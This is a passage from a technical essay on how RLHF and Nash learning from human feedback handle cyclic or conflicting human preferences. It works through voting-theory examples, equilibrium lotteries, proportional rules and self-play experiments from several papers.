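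B gets a quarter of C's weight, although more people rank B first. This would be sensible in a contest. A beats B heavily and loses to C only narrowly, so a player has to choose C much more often than B to avoid losing on average to an opponent who keeps answering A. The calculation doesn't use the number of people who rank C first.

For these three rankings, a response's weight is the share of people who rank it first or last, minus the share who rank it second. For B, that is 30% + 25% − 45% = 10%. If one person in a hundred switched from B, C, A to A, B, C, they would move A from last place to first and C from second to last, yet A's weight would stay at 50% and C's would rise from 40% to 42%.

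The chances for each group are as follows:

| Ranking | Share of people | Chance of first choice | Chance of second choice | Chance of last choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A, B, C** | 45% | 50% | 10% | 40% |
| **B, C, A** | 30% | 10% | 40% | 50% |
| **C, A, B** | 25% | 40% | 50% | 10% |

With the randomised answer, people who rank B first are five times as likely to get their last choice as their first. Across the whole population, 35.5% get their first choice and the same share get their last. If the model always answered A, 45% would get their first choice and 30% their last.

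### Three types of people

Munos and colleagues argue that an even mixture reflects a diverse population, and they base this on a different three-way cycle. One type of person prefers A to B, another prefers B to C, and a third prefers C to A. Each type has no preference in the other two comparisons and chooses at random. Each type therefore favours one of the three responses, and when the types are almost equally common, the equilibrium gives each response about a third of the weight.

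With nearly equal types, though, every share and every weight is close to a third, so the example can't show whether the weights follow the types' favourites. Unequal shares can:

| Preference | Share of people | Favourite | Favourite's equilibrium weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A over B** | 20% | A | 30% |
| **B over C** | 30% | B | 50% |
| **C over A** | 50% | C | 20% |

Half of the people favour C, but it gets the smallest weight. People who have no preference in a comparison split evenly, so the margin of A over B is the 20% who care about that comparison. By the rule for cycles of three, that 20% becomes the weight of C. Each response therefore gets a weight equal to the share of people who don't care about it either way. In the formulas from the original example, the weight of A also goes up as the type that favours A becomes rarer.

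B gets half the weight when half the people have no objection to it, so one could defend these weights as a compromise. That would be a different reason to like the equilibrium from saying that it represents each type. The defence also fails in the example with full rankings, where a response loses weight as more people rank it second.

The example is more convincing on its other point, that a small change in the population barely moves the equilibrium weights but can switch RLHF from one response to another.

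### When 51% is enough to take everything

The weights change smoothly only while the cycle lasts. In the population with full rankings, suppose the group that ranks the responses A, B, C grows at the expense of the other two:

| Share ranking A, B, C | Share ranking B, C, A | Share ranking C, A, B | Weight of A | Weight of B | Weight of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 30% | 25% | 50% | 10% | 40% |
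| 49% | 28% | 23% | 54% | 2% | 44% |
| 51% | 27% | 22% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

At 51%, A beats C as well as B, so it is a Condorcet winner and is always chosen. C's probability of being chosen drops from 44% to zero, although only one person in a hundred has stopped ranking it first.

Liu and colleagues prove that, without ties or a KL penalty, the equilibrium mixes responses exactly when there is no Condorcet winner. They present this mixing as a way to preserve minority preferences, since RLHF with a vanishing penalty tends to collapse to a single response whether or not a Condorcet winner exists. But whether the equilibrium mixes responses depends on the pattern of majorities, not on the size of any minority. In the last row of the table, 49% of people have a favourite that the model never gives.

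A minority's favourite can also disappear when the equilibrium does mix. Liu and colleagues give a preference table for four responses in which A beats B, B beats C, C beats D, and D beats A. Three equally large groups with the following rankings would produce it:

- D, C, A, B
- B, C, D, A
- A, B, C, D

The only equilibrium chooses A, B and C with probability one third each and never chooses D, because D would win only four ninths of its comparisons against that mixture. Yet a third of the people rank D first, and nobody ranks C first.

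A KL penalty keeps such responses possible, but the starting model largely determines how often each one appears. Suppose 51% of people prefer response A to response B, and the penalty has strength 0.1. The penalised equilibrium multiplies the starting model's odds of A over B by about 1.11. If the starting model gave B 50% of the time, the trained model gives it 48% of the time. If it gave B 10% of the time, the trained model gives it 9%, even though 49% of people prefer B.

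### Matching the population

A developer who wants a model's answers to reflect the population could aim for that directly. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) calls this goal distributional pluralism, meaning that the model should give each answer about as often as people in a chosen group do. It suits questions of taste or opinion better than questions of fact, where the model shouldn't repeat a mistake just because many people make it. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) notes that many researchers measure how closely models match a group's answers, but few try to train models to match them.

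Shi and colleagues ask whether a preference game could produce a match if developers chose its payoffs well. When Bradley-Terry scores fit, their target is

π*(y) proportional to exp( r(y) )

When there are two possible responses, this method gives each one in proportion to the share of people who prefer it. If 51% of people prefer one response, the method gives that response 51% of the time, whereas the ordinary preference game gives it every time.

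For every pair of responses, the Bradley-Terry odds equal the ratio of their target probabilities, so developers could learn a payoff based on that ratio from comparisons. Shi and colleagues consider payoffs of this kind. The payoff for one response against another may be any smooth function of the ratio, and the payoff when both players give the same response is a constant. Neither the function nor the constant may depend on how many responses exist. They prove that no such payoff makes the target the game's only equilibrium for every possible target. Replacing preference probabilities with log odds, or with any other smooth function of those probabilities, therefore can't guarantee that the equilibrium matches the target.

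The proof leaves one way out, which is to let the payoffs depend on the number of responses, n. The first player then receives n − 1 if both players give the same response, and loses π*(j)/π*(i) for giving i against j. Suppose the target is 60% A and 40% B. The first player gains 1 for a match, loses 2/3 for A against B, and loses 3/2 for B against A. Giving A 60% of the time yields an average payoff of zero whatever the opponent does:

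- Against A: 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3/2 = 0
- Against B: −0.6 × 2/3 + 0.4 × 1 = 0

However, a language model could give an enormous and unknown number of responses. The game has also become about guessing the opponent's answer, which has little to do with giving a better one.

The impossibility result covers games without a KL penalty. RLHF reaches the same target if its KL penalty has strength 1 and the reference policy gives every response equal probability, as the formula for RLHF's ideal policy shows. But this target is defined only for preferences that Bradley-Terry scores fit, and Shi and colleagues say it is not yet clear how to extend it to other preferences, including cycles.

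*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the share of people who rank each response first as its target, which does apply to cycles. Drawing one person at random and giving that person's favourite would match these shares exactly, but a preference table doesn't contain enough information to work them out. If half the people rank the responses A, B, C and half rank them C, B, A, every comparison splits evenly. The same happens if half rank them B, A, C and half rank them C, A, B, yet A is the favourite of half the people in the first population and of nobody in the second.

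A table does set an upper limit on each share. Everyone whose favourite is A will choose A in every comparison, so their share can't exceed A's lowest vote share. Kim and colleagues make each response's probability proportional to its lowest vote share. In the 45/30/25 population, the lowest shares are 45% for A, 30% for B and 25% for C, so the rule exactly matches the shares of first choices. When the largest group grows to 51%, A's probability is 51% rather than 100%.

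A response's share of the answers doesn't always exactly match the share of people who rank it first. In Liu and colleagues' table, each of the four responses has a lowest share of one third, so the rule gives each a quarter of the answers, even though a third of people rank D first and nobody ranks C first. Kim and colleagues also prove that, with M responses, no method that uses only a preference table can guarantee that every favourite gets more than 2/M of its proportional share. For 100 responses, that is 2%.

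No rule can guarantee every favourite some probability and also give a Condorcet winner all of it. Kim and colleagues therefore add a setting that moves their rule gradually from proportional shares towards a single winner. They tested it on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films and compared each method's choices with films picked at random:

| Method | Win rate against random films | Smallest fraction of its proportional share that any favourite received |
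|---|---|---|
| **RLHF** | 78% | 0 |
| **NLHF** | 77% | 0 |
| **Proportional rule** | 60% | 0.49 |

RLHF and NLHF each left out at least one film that somebody ranked first. The proportional rule didn't, but its choices were much less popular overall.

The rule was harder to apply to a language model. Kim and colleagues trained a small model to name the favourite colours of 1,000 simulated people, who had ten colours to choose from. The worst-served colour received only 9% of its proportional share. Direct preference optimization, a version of RLHF that needs no separate reward model, did worse, leaving at least one favourite with almost nothing.

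### Fair before the draw, unpopular after it

Even if an equilibrium mixture doesn't represent people in proportion, one might defend it as a fair lottery. *Ex-ante versus Ex-post* (2026) explains the usual distinction between fairness before the draw (ex ante) and after it (ex post). A lottery is fair ex ante if the prospects it offers people are fair. To be fair ex post, it must produce a fair result every time.

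Brandl and colleagues give a simple argument for judging a randomised answer before the draw. If half of a group prefers one option and half prefers the other, choosing either one favours half the group for no good reason, whereas a coin toss treats both halves alike. They follow Condorcet in treating a cycle as a kind of tie, because no option is the undisputed winner.

This is a good argument for some lottery, but it doesn't single out the equilibrium. With the same assumed values as before (1, 1/2 and 0 for first, second and last choices), each group in the 45/30/25 population can expect the following average value before the draw:

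| Ranking | Equilibrium | In proportion to first choices | One third each | Always A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A, B, C (45%)** | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| **B, C, A (30%)** | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| **C, A, B (25%)** | 0.65 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| **Everyone** | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.58 |

The equilibrium is best for the smallest group. The worst-off group would do better with either of the other lotteries, and the average person would do at least as well. These figures depend on the assumed values, but the group that ranks B first has a particular reason to complain, because it is larger than the group that ranks C first, yet its favourite is a quarter as likely to be chosen.

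After the draw, a majority would still prefer some other response: 55% if the model answers A, 70% if it answers B and 75% if it answers C. When there is a cycle, every rule leaves a dissatisfied majority, but some rules leave a smaller one. It averages 64.5% under the equilibrium and would be 55% if the model always answered A. Under the equilibrium, two people who ask the same question would get different responses 58% of the time, and nothing about either person would explain the difference.

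Whether people accept a lottery depends partly on how often it is repeated. Brandl and colleagues suggest using maximal lotteries for choices that recur often enough for good and bad draws to even out, such as where coworkers have lunch each day or which song an internet radio station plays next. They warn that when a choice is rarely repeated, cautious people may prefer a guaranteed outcome to a lottery that is better on average.

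A chatbot's developer sees the average over millions of conversations, but each user sees only a few draws. Someone who asks for a new recipe every evening may welcome the variety, and Halpern and colleagues also see particular value in varied responses for creative work. Someone who asks once whether to accept a job offer gets only one draw, so later draws can't make up for a bad answer.

A developer may not need a lottery even if it doesn't personalise answers. Halpern and colleagues describe systems that show several responses together. In the 45/30/25 population, a model that offered A, B and C side by side would give everyone their favourite, but they would have more to read.

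## Whether the gains from self-play come from handling cycles

Researchers often report that self-play produces better language models than standard RLHF. Such results support the argument about cycles only if cycles are the reason for the gain, and a switch to self-play usually changes several other things as well:

- Self-play collects comparisons of the model's latest answers, while some versions of RLHF reuse an old dataset.
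- The judge that supplies the comparisons may be more accurate.
- A preference model that reads two responses side by side may predict even perfectly orderly preferences better than a reward model that scores each one alone.
- Game methods often add penalties that keep each update small, which can stabilise any kind of training.

Any of these could improve a model even if nobody's preferences ever formed a cycle.

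### Fourteen summarisation models

Munos and colleagues fitted a reward model and a preference model to the same 92,820 human comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. They used the reward model for standard RLHF and the preference model for twelve versions of NLHF. PaLM 2, a much larger language model, then judged 2,000 pairs of summaries for each pairing of models.

Most of the NLHF versions differ only in the opponent. In plain self-play, the opponent is the current model π. Nash-MD, the method that Munos and colleagues propose, uses a blend of the current model and the starting model:

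opponent(y) proportional to π(y)^(1−β) · π_ref(y)^β

At β = 0 this is self-play, and at β = 1 the opponent never changes.

| β | Win rate against RLHF |
|---|---|
| **0 (self-play)** | 48.9% |
| **0.125** | 59.8% |
| **0.25** | 51.9% |
| **0.375** | 56.1% |
| **0.5** | 50.1% |
| **0.625** | 43.6% |
| **0.75** | 28.4% |
| **1 (fixed opponent)** | 14.8% |

Self-play tied with RLHF, within a margin of error of up to 2.3 points. Nash-MD with β = 0.125 clearly beat RLHF, but it was the best of twelve versions, and results for neighbouring values of β differ by more than the margin of error, so luck in training may have helped.

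Munos and colleagues say they were not trying to show that either method is better. The preference model agreed with people slightly more often than the reward model did (78% against 76%), and the two approaches used KL penalties of different strengths. The results also depend heavily on the judge. Self-play beat RLHF by 74.1% to 25.9% on the measure that NLHF training maximises, which combines the smaller preference model's judgments with the KL penalty. The penalty may explain part of that lead, but a policy can also learn to score well with its training judge in ways that don't raise its score with another judge.

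PaLM 2's verdicts appear to contain a cycle. Nash-MD with β = 0.5 beat RLHF 50.1% of the time, RLHF beat self-play 51.1% of the time, and self-play beat Nash-MD with β = 0.5 50.1% of the time. A model that averages parameters from successive stages of training forms a similar loop with RLHF and self-play, with win rates of 51.0%, 51.1% and 51.2%. All these win rates are within the margin of error of 50%, and three equally good models would form a loop by chance a quarter of the time. Each figure also averages over many posts, so there may be no cycle among the summaries of any single post. Since Nash-MD with β = 0.125 beat all thirteen other models, the equilibrium among the fourteen consists of that model alone, whether or not the cycles below it are real.

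### Why a moving opponent helps without cycles

The version that trained against a fixed opponent did worst. Munos and colleagues suspect that it overfitted to quirks of the preference model. But overfitting should have raised its score on its own training measure, and there it scored 93.3% against the starting model, compared with 98.1% for self-play.

A simpler explanation for the gains from self-play is that a model learns little from an opponent it already beats. Suppose Bradley-Terry scores fit the preferences perfectly and the starting model's responses score 0. A policy that improves its score from 3 to 4 raises its win rate against the starting model from 95% to 98%. Against an opponent with a score of 3, the same improvement raises the win rate from 50% to 73%. An opponent that improves along with the model therefore keeps the training signal strong even without cycles.

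Keeping the reward model up to date can have a similar benefit. Swamy and colleagues compared their self-play method, on control tasks, with a baseline whose reward model learned continuously from the agent's latest behaviour. When they froze the reward model partway through training, the baseline's performance consistently fell. They also point out that reward-based training resembles self-play if the reward model is updated often enough.

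### Cycles built for the test

Swamy and colleagues tested self-play on cycles, but they built the cycles themselves and did not train language models. In one test, they pooled three groups in various proportions. Each group ranked the same three options consistently, but the groups' rankings conflicted. Self-play came very close to the equilibrium mixture, while reward modelling typically settled on a single option.

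In another test, a simulated robot moved on a plane. The artificial judge preferred runs that ended further round the circle, by up to 45 degrees, and, within the same slice of the circle, runs that ended farther from the centre. No direction is best, so an equilibrium policy should end in every direction equally often. Instead, the robot's end point kept moving round the circle during training. Averaged over all of training, its behaviour was close to the equilibrium, but a rival could have beaten the current policy by ending slightly further round.

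Self-play also matched or beat reward modelling when a single score determined every preference, which rules out cycles. When Swamy and colleagues reversed some of the labels at random, self-play did noticeably worse on some tasks, probably because a reward model averages out such errors.

For language models, researchers have built cycles by changing the criterion from one pair to the next. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, introduced the General Preference Model, which gives each response a list of numbers instead of one score and, with a long enough list, can represent any preference table. They tested it on cycles made from UltraFeedback, a dataset in which a language model rated responses on helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, follow that work and spell out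 a recipe. They choose three responses, each of which beats another on a different criterion, and label each pair by the criterion that produces the required winner. These invented ratings would qualify:

| | Honesty | Truthfulness | Helpfulness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 5 | 5 | 3 | 13 |
| **B** | 4 | 4 | 3 | 11 |
| **C** | 4 | 3 | 4 | 11 |

A beats B on honesty, B beats C on truthfulness, and C beats A on helpfulness. This cycle comes from the labelling rule, which compares each pair on only one criterion. A has the highest total and is ahead of C on two of the three criteria, so a judge who used all the ratings for every pair would probably choose A.

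The General Preference Model predicted these labels with 100% accuracy on four such datasets, while a Bradley-Terry model scored between 50% and 62.9%. Any method that ranks the responses can get at most two of the three comparisons in a cycle right, or 66.7%. The experiment shows that the General Preference Model can learn a cycle but provides no evidence that people's preferences contain one.

Huang and colleagues proposed a Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model, which predicts the log odds of A over B as r(A) − r(B) plus a separate cyclic term. They built a dataset in which three responses form a cycle and a fourth beats all of them. Accuracy first rose from 50% to about 75%, as the models learned that the fourth response wins its three comparisons, and then towards 100% as they learned the cycle. The hybrid model completed the first stage faster than the General Preference Model. But the equilibrium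 policy for this dataset always gives the fourth response, which a Bradley-Terry model would also rank first, so learning the cycle does not change the best policy.

On ordinary data, the hybrid model's advantage is small. Huang and colleagues tested it on RewardBench 2, which mostly measures whether a model can pick the best of four answers. Built on Gemma-2B-it, a small language model, the hybrid model had an accuracy of 57.63%, 1.23 points above the best General Preference Model and 1.70 above Bradley-Terry. Built on the larger Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it beat Bradley-Terry, the best alternative, by 0.85 points.

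Even these gains are hard to attribute to cycles, because a single accurate score for each answer would be enough to pick the best of four. Huang and colleagues also acknowledge that the cyclic term may capture some of the ordinary ranking, because the numbers it uses do not average to zero as their theory requires. Removing a constraint meant to keep the term purely cyclic raised accuracy by 0.58 points in one version and lowered it by 0.97 in another.

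None of these experiments trained a model on cycles found in people's choices. Munos and colleagues used human comparisons but did not check them for cycles. The cyclic datasets came from a language model's ratings, and the cycles in the control tasks came from rules that Swamy and colleagues wrote.

### The same self-play with a Bradley-Terry judge

A more informative experiment keeps the self-play procedure but replaces the judge with a Bradley-Terry reward model, which cannot represent a cycle. Any gain that remains must come from something other than handling cycles.

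Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization*, made this comparison with a model based on Llama-3-8B. In each of three rounds, the model answered new prompts and a judge compared its answers. The researchers evaluated the results on the benchmarks AlpacaEval 2.0, with scores corrected for answer length, and Arena-Hard, which uses harder prompts.

| Training | Judge | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
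|---|---|---|---|
| **None (starting model)** | – | 16.0% | 10.2% |
| **Repeated direct preference optimization** | Bradley-Terry | 28.3% | 24.2% |
| **Repeated direct preference optimization** | Pairwise | 28.5% | 29.6% |
| **Self-play** | Bradley-Terry | 37.6% | 34.7% |
| **Self-play** | Pairwise | 42.6% | 37.8% |

The Bradley-Terry judge ranks every set of answers consistently, so gains made with it cannot come from handling cycles. With this judge, direct preference optimization, which also used fresh answers in every round, gained about 12 points on AlpacaEval without self-play. Switching to the self-play update added 9.3 points, and then switching to the pairwise judge added another 5.0. On Arena-Hard, the pairwise judge added 3.1 points. Thus 81% of the total improvement on AlpacaEval and 89% of that on Arena-Hard was achieved with the Bradley-Terry judge.

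The remaining gain might come from handling cycles, but it might also come from a more accurate judge. Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that pairwise models predict preferences more accurately than Bradley-Terry models. On Arena-Hard, the pairwise judge helped direct preference optimization more than it helped self-play, although direct preference optimization assumes Bradley-Terry scores and so isn't designed to handle cycles.

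*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* and Huang and colleagues also ran the same self-play with different judges. In each round, the model wrote several answers to a prompt, and training made an answer more likely if it beat the others on average. The following scores are from AlpacaEval 2.0, corrected for length, after three rounds:

| Judge that can represent cycles | Starting model | Bradley-Terry judge | Judge that can represent cycles | Difference |
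|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Pairwise model** | 16.0% | 37.6% | 42.6% | +5.0 |
| **General Preference Model, 2B** | 23.1% | 40.0% | 36.1% | −3.9 |
| **General Preference Model, 8B** | 23.1% | 42.6% | 39.5% | −3.1 |
| **Hybrid model, 2B** | 33.1% | 40.1% | 43.0% | +2.9 |
| **Hybrid model, 8B** | 33.1% | 40.6% | 40.6% | +0.1 |

In every row, self-play with a Bradley-Terry judge greatly improved the starting model. Using a judge that can represent cycles instead helped in some comparisons and hurt in others, with an average gain of 0.2 points over the five. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* reports a benefit from the General Preference Model because its main comparison uses win rates that aren't corrected for length. Models trained with the General Preference Model had higher uncorrected win rates with both sizes of judge, but their answers were also 17% and 22% longer.

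Huang and colleagues improved their results further by changing the judge between rounds. In round t, they multiplied the score part by 1 + λ/√t and the cyclic part by 1 − λ/√t. With λ = 1, the cyclic part had no weight in the first round, 0.29 of its normal weight in the second and 0.42 in the third. This schedule raised the 8B hybrid's result from 40.6% to 41.9%, while λ = −1, which emphasises the cyclic part, lowered it to 38.7%. They explain that a model should learn broad differences in quality before finer ones. The best result came with the cyclic part at less than half its normal weight in every round, but the schedule also enlarged the score part, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the cyclic part.

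AlpacaEval is not well suited to detecting the benefit of an equilibrium, because it compares each model only with GPT-4 Turbo, while an equilibrium's guarantee covers every opponent. The tournament of summarisation models is closer to the right test because it shows each model's worst result. The lowest win rate for Nash-MD with β = 0.125 was 53.0%, against another version of Nash-MD, while self-play's lowest was 40.8%.

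### Two steps when the cyclic part is small

Even with a judge that can represent cycles, the game may add little to RLHF. Koriyama and Liang study what happens when scores almost fit the preference table. Each step of their game procedure finds the best penalised reply to the current policy:

new π(y) proportional to π_ref(y) · exp( Σₓ π(x) · U(x, y) )

Here U(x, y) can be the log odds of y over x. The procedure starts from the reference policy, so the first step rewards each response for its average log odds against the reference policy's responses. This step is RLHF with that average as the score. The second step averages over the improved policy's responses instead, so the reward also depends on the part of the table that scores can't fit.

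Xing's table with ranked majorities illustrates the difference. Its log odds are 0.4 for A over B, 0.4 for A over C and 2.0 for B over C. If the reference policy gives each response equally often, the procedure produces these policies:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reference policy** | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| **After one step** | 38% | 49% | 13% |
| **After two steps** | 47% | 41% | 12% |
| **Final policy** | 46% | 40% | 14% |

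The first step favours B, as RLHF does, because B easily beats C. By the second step, C has become rare and A overtakes B. Further steps hardly change the policy. Koriyama and Liang prove that whenever the part of the preferences that scores can't fit is small, the main correction arrives at the second step and stays the same afterwards.

This table has no majority cycle, so a method that represents the whole table can outperform RLHF simply by not counting easy wins over responses the model no longer gives.

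Koriyama and Liang also show that training is faster when the table is orderly. If score differences can approximate every U(x, y) to within 0.3, each step of their Markov chain removes at least 70% of the remaining distance to the final policy. They suggest that two rounds may be enough when each round is expensive. But a round in practice may be only part of a full step, so continued improvement isn't a sign of cycles. In Huang and colleagues' experiment with the 2B Bradley-Terry judge, for example, the win rate rose in all three rounds, from 37.4% to 38.8% and then 40.1%.

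### When the training itself goes in circles

If the table does contain a large cycle, self-play can create a problem of its own. A standard update with learning rate η is

new π(y) proportional to π(y) · exp( η · P(y ≻ π) )

In the symmetric cycle, the policy favours first A, then C, then B, much like simple self-play in rock-paper-scissors. The average over many updates approaches the even mixture, but the latest policy keeps circling and, with a fixed learning rate, drifts outwards. This circling matters because developers normally release the latest model. Keeping many old models, as programs built for contests do, takes a lot of memory when each is a large language model.

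The KL penalty pulls the policy back towards the reference policy at every update:

new π(y) proportional to π(y)^(1−ητ) · π_ref(y)^(ητ) · exp( η · P(y ≻ π) )

Nash-MD also replaces the opponent π in the last term with the blend π^(1−ητ) · π_ref^(ητ), so the policy no longer reacts only to its own latest position. For small departures from the even mixture, with an even reference policy and a learning rate of 1, the methods compare as follows:

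| Method | Penalty strength τ | Effect on the distance from the even mixture |
|---|---|---|
| **Full best reply at each step** | 0.01 | Grows nearly tenfold per step |
| **Gradual self-play** | 0 | Grows 35% per circuit of about 65 updates |
| **Gradual self-play** | 0.01 | Shrinks 29% per circuit |
| **Nash-MD** | 0.01 | Shrinks 30% per circuit |

The penalty alone doesn't guarantee convergence, because a full best reply overshoots unless τ is above about 0.1. *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization* therefore adds a second penalty for moving away from the previous policy, which turns the best reply into the gradual update. The paper proves that the latest policy then approaches the equilibrium of the penalised game if no response's probability moves too far from its starting value.

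The mixed opponent adds almost nothing in this small example. Its advantage is in the general proof. Munos and colleagues show that, with a suitably decreasing learning rate, the KL divergence between the equilibrium and Nash-MD's policy after T updates is at most

8 / ( τ² · (T + 1) )

This bound doesn't depend on how unlikely the rarest response is, whereas a known bound for ordinary self-play with a KL penalty does. A language model gives most possible responses a tiny probability, so the difference could be large. But the guarantee is weak at realistic settings. In the summarisation experiment, τ was 0.008 and training lasted 10,000 steps, which gives a bound of 12.5. A policy could satisfy that and still be far from the equilibrium. The practical algorithm also takes simpler steps than the one in the proof.

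Nash-MD's success with summaries is consistent with less circling, but the experiment didn't test for it. A direct test would compare the final model with its own earlier versions, as DeepMind did for StarCraft II, to see whether any of them beat it. A drop in benchmark scores isn't enough to show circling, because scores can also fall when the judge's preferences contain no cycles. In one set of runs in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, the length-corrected score fell between the second and third rounds from 40.8% to 39.0% with the General Preference Model as judge, and from 41.8% to 40.4% with a Bradley-Terry judge, which cannot represent cycles.
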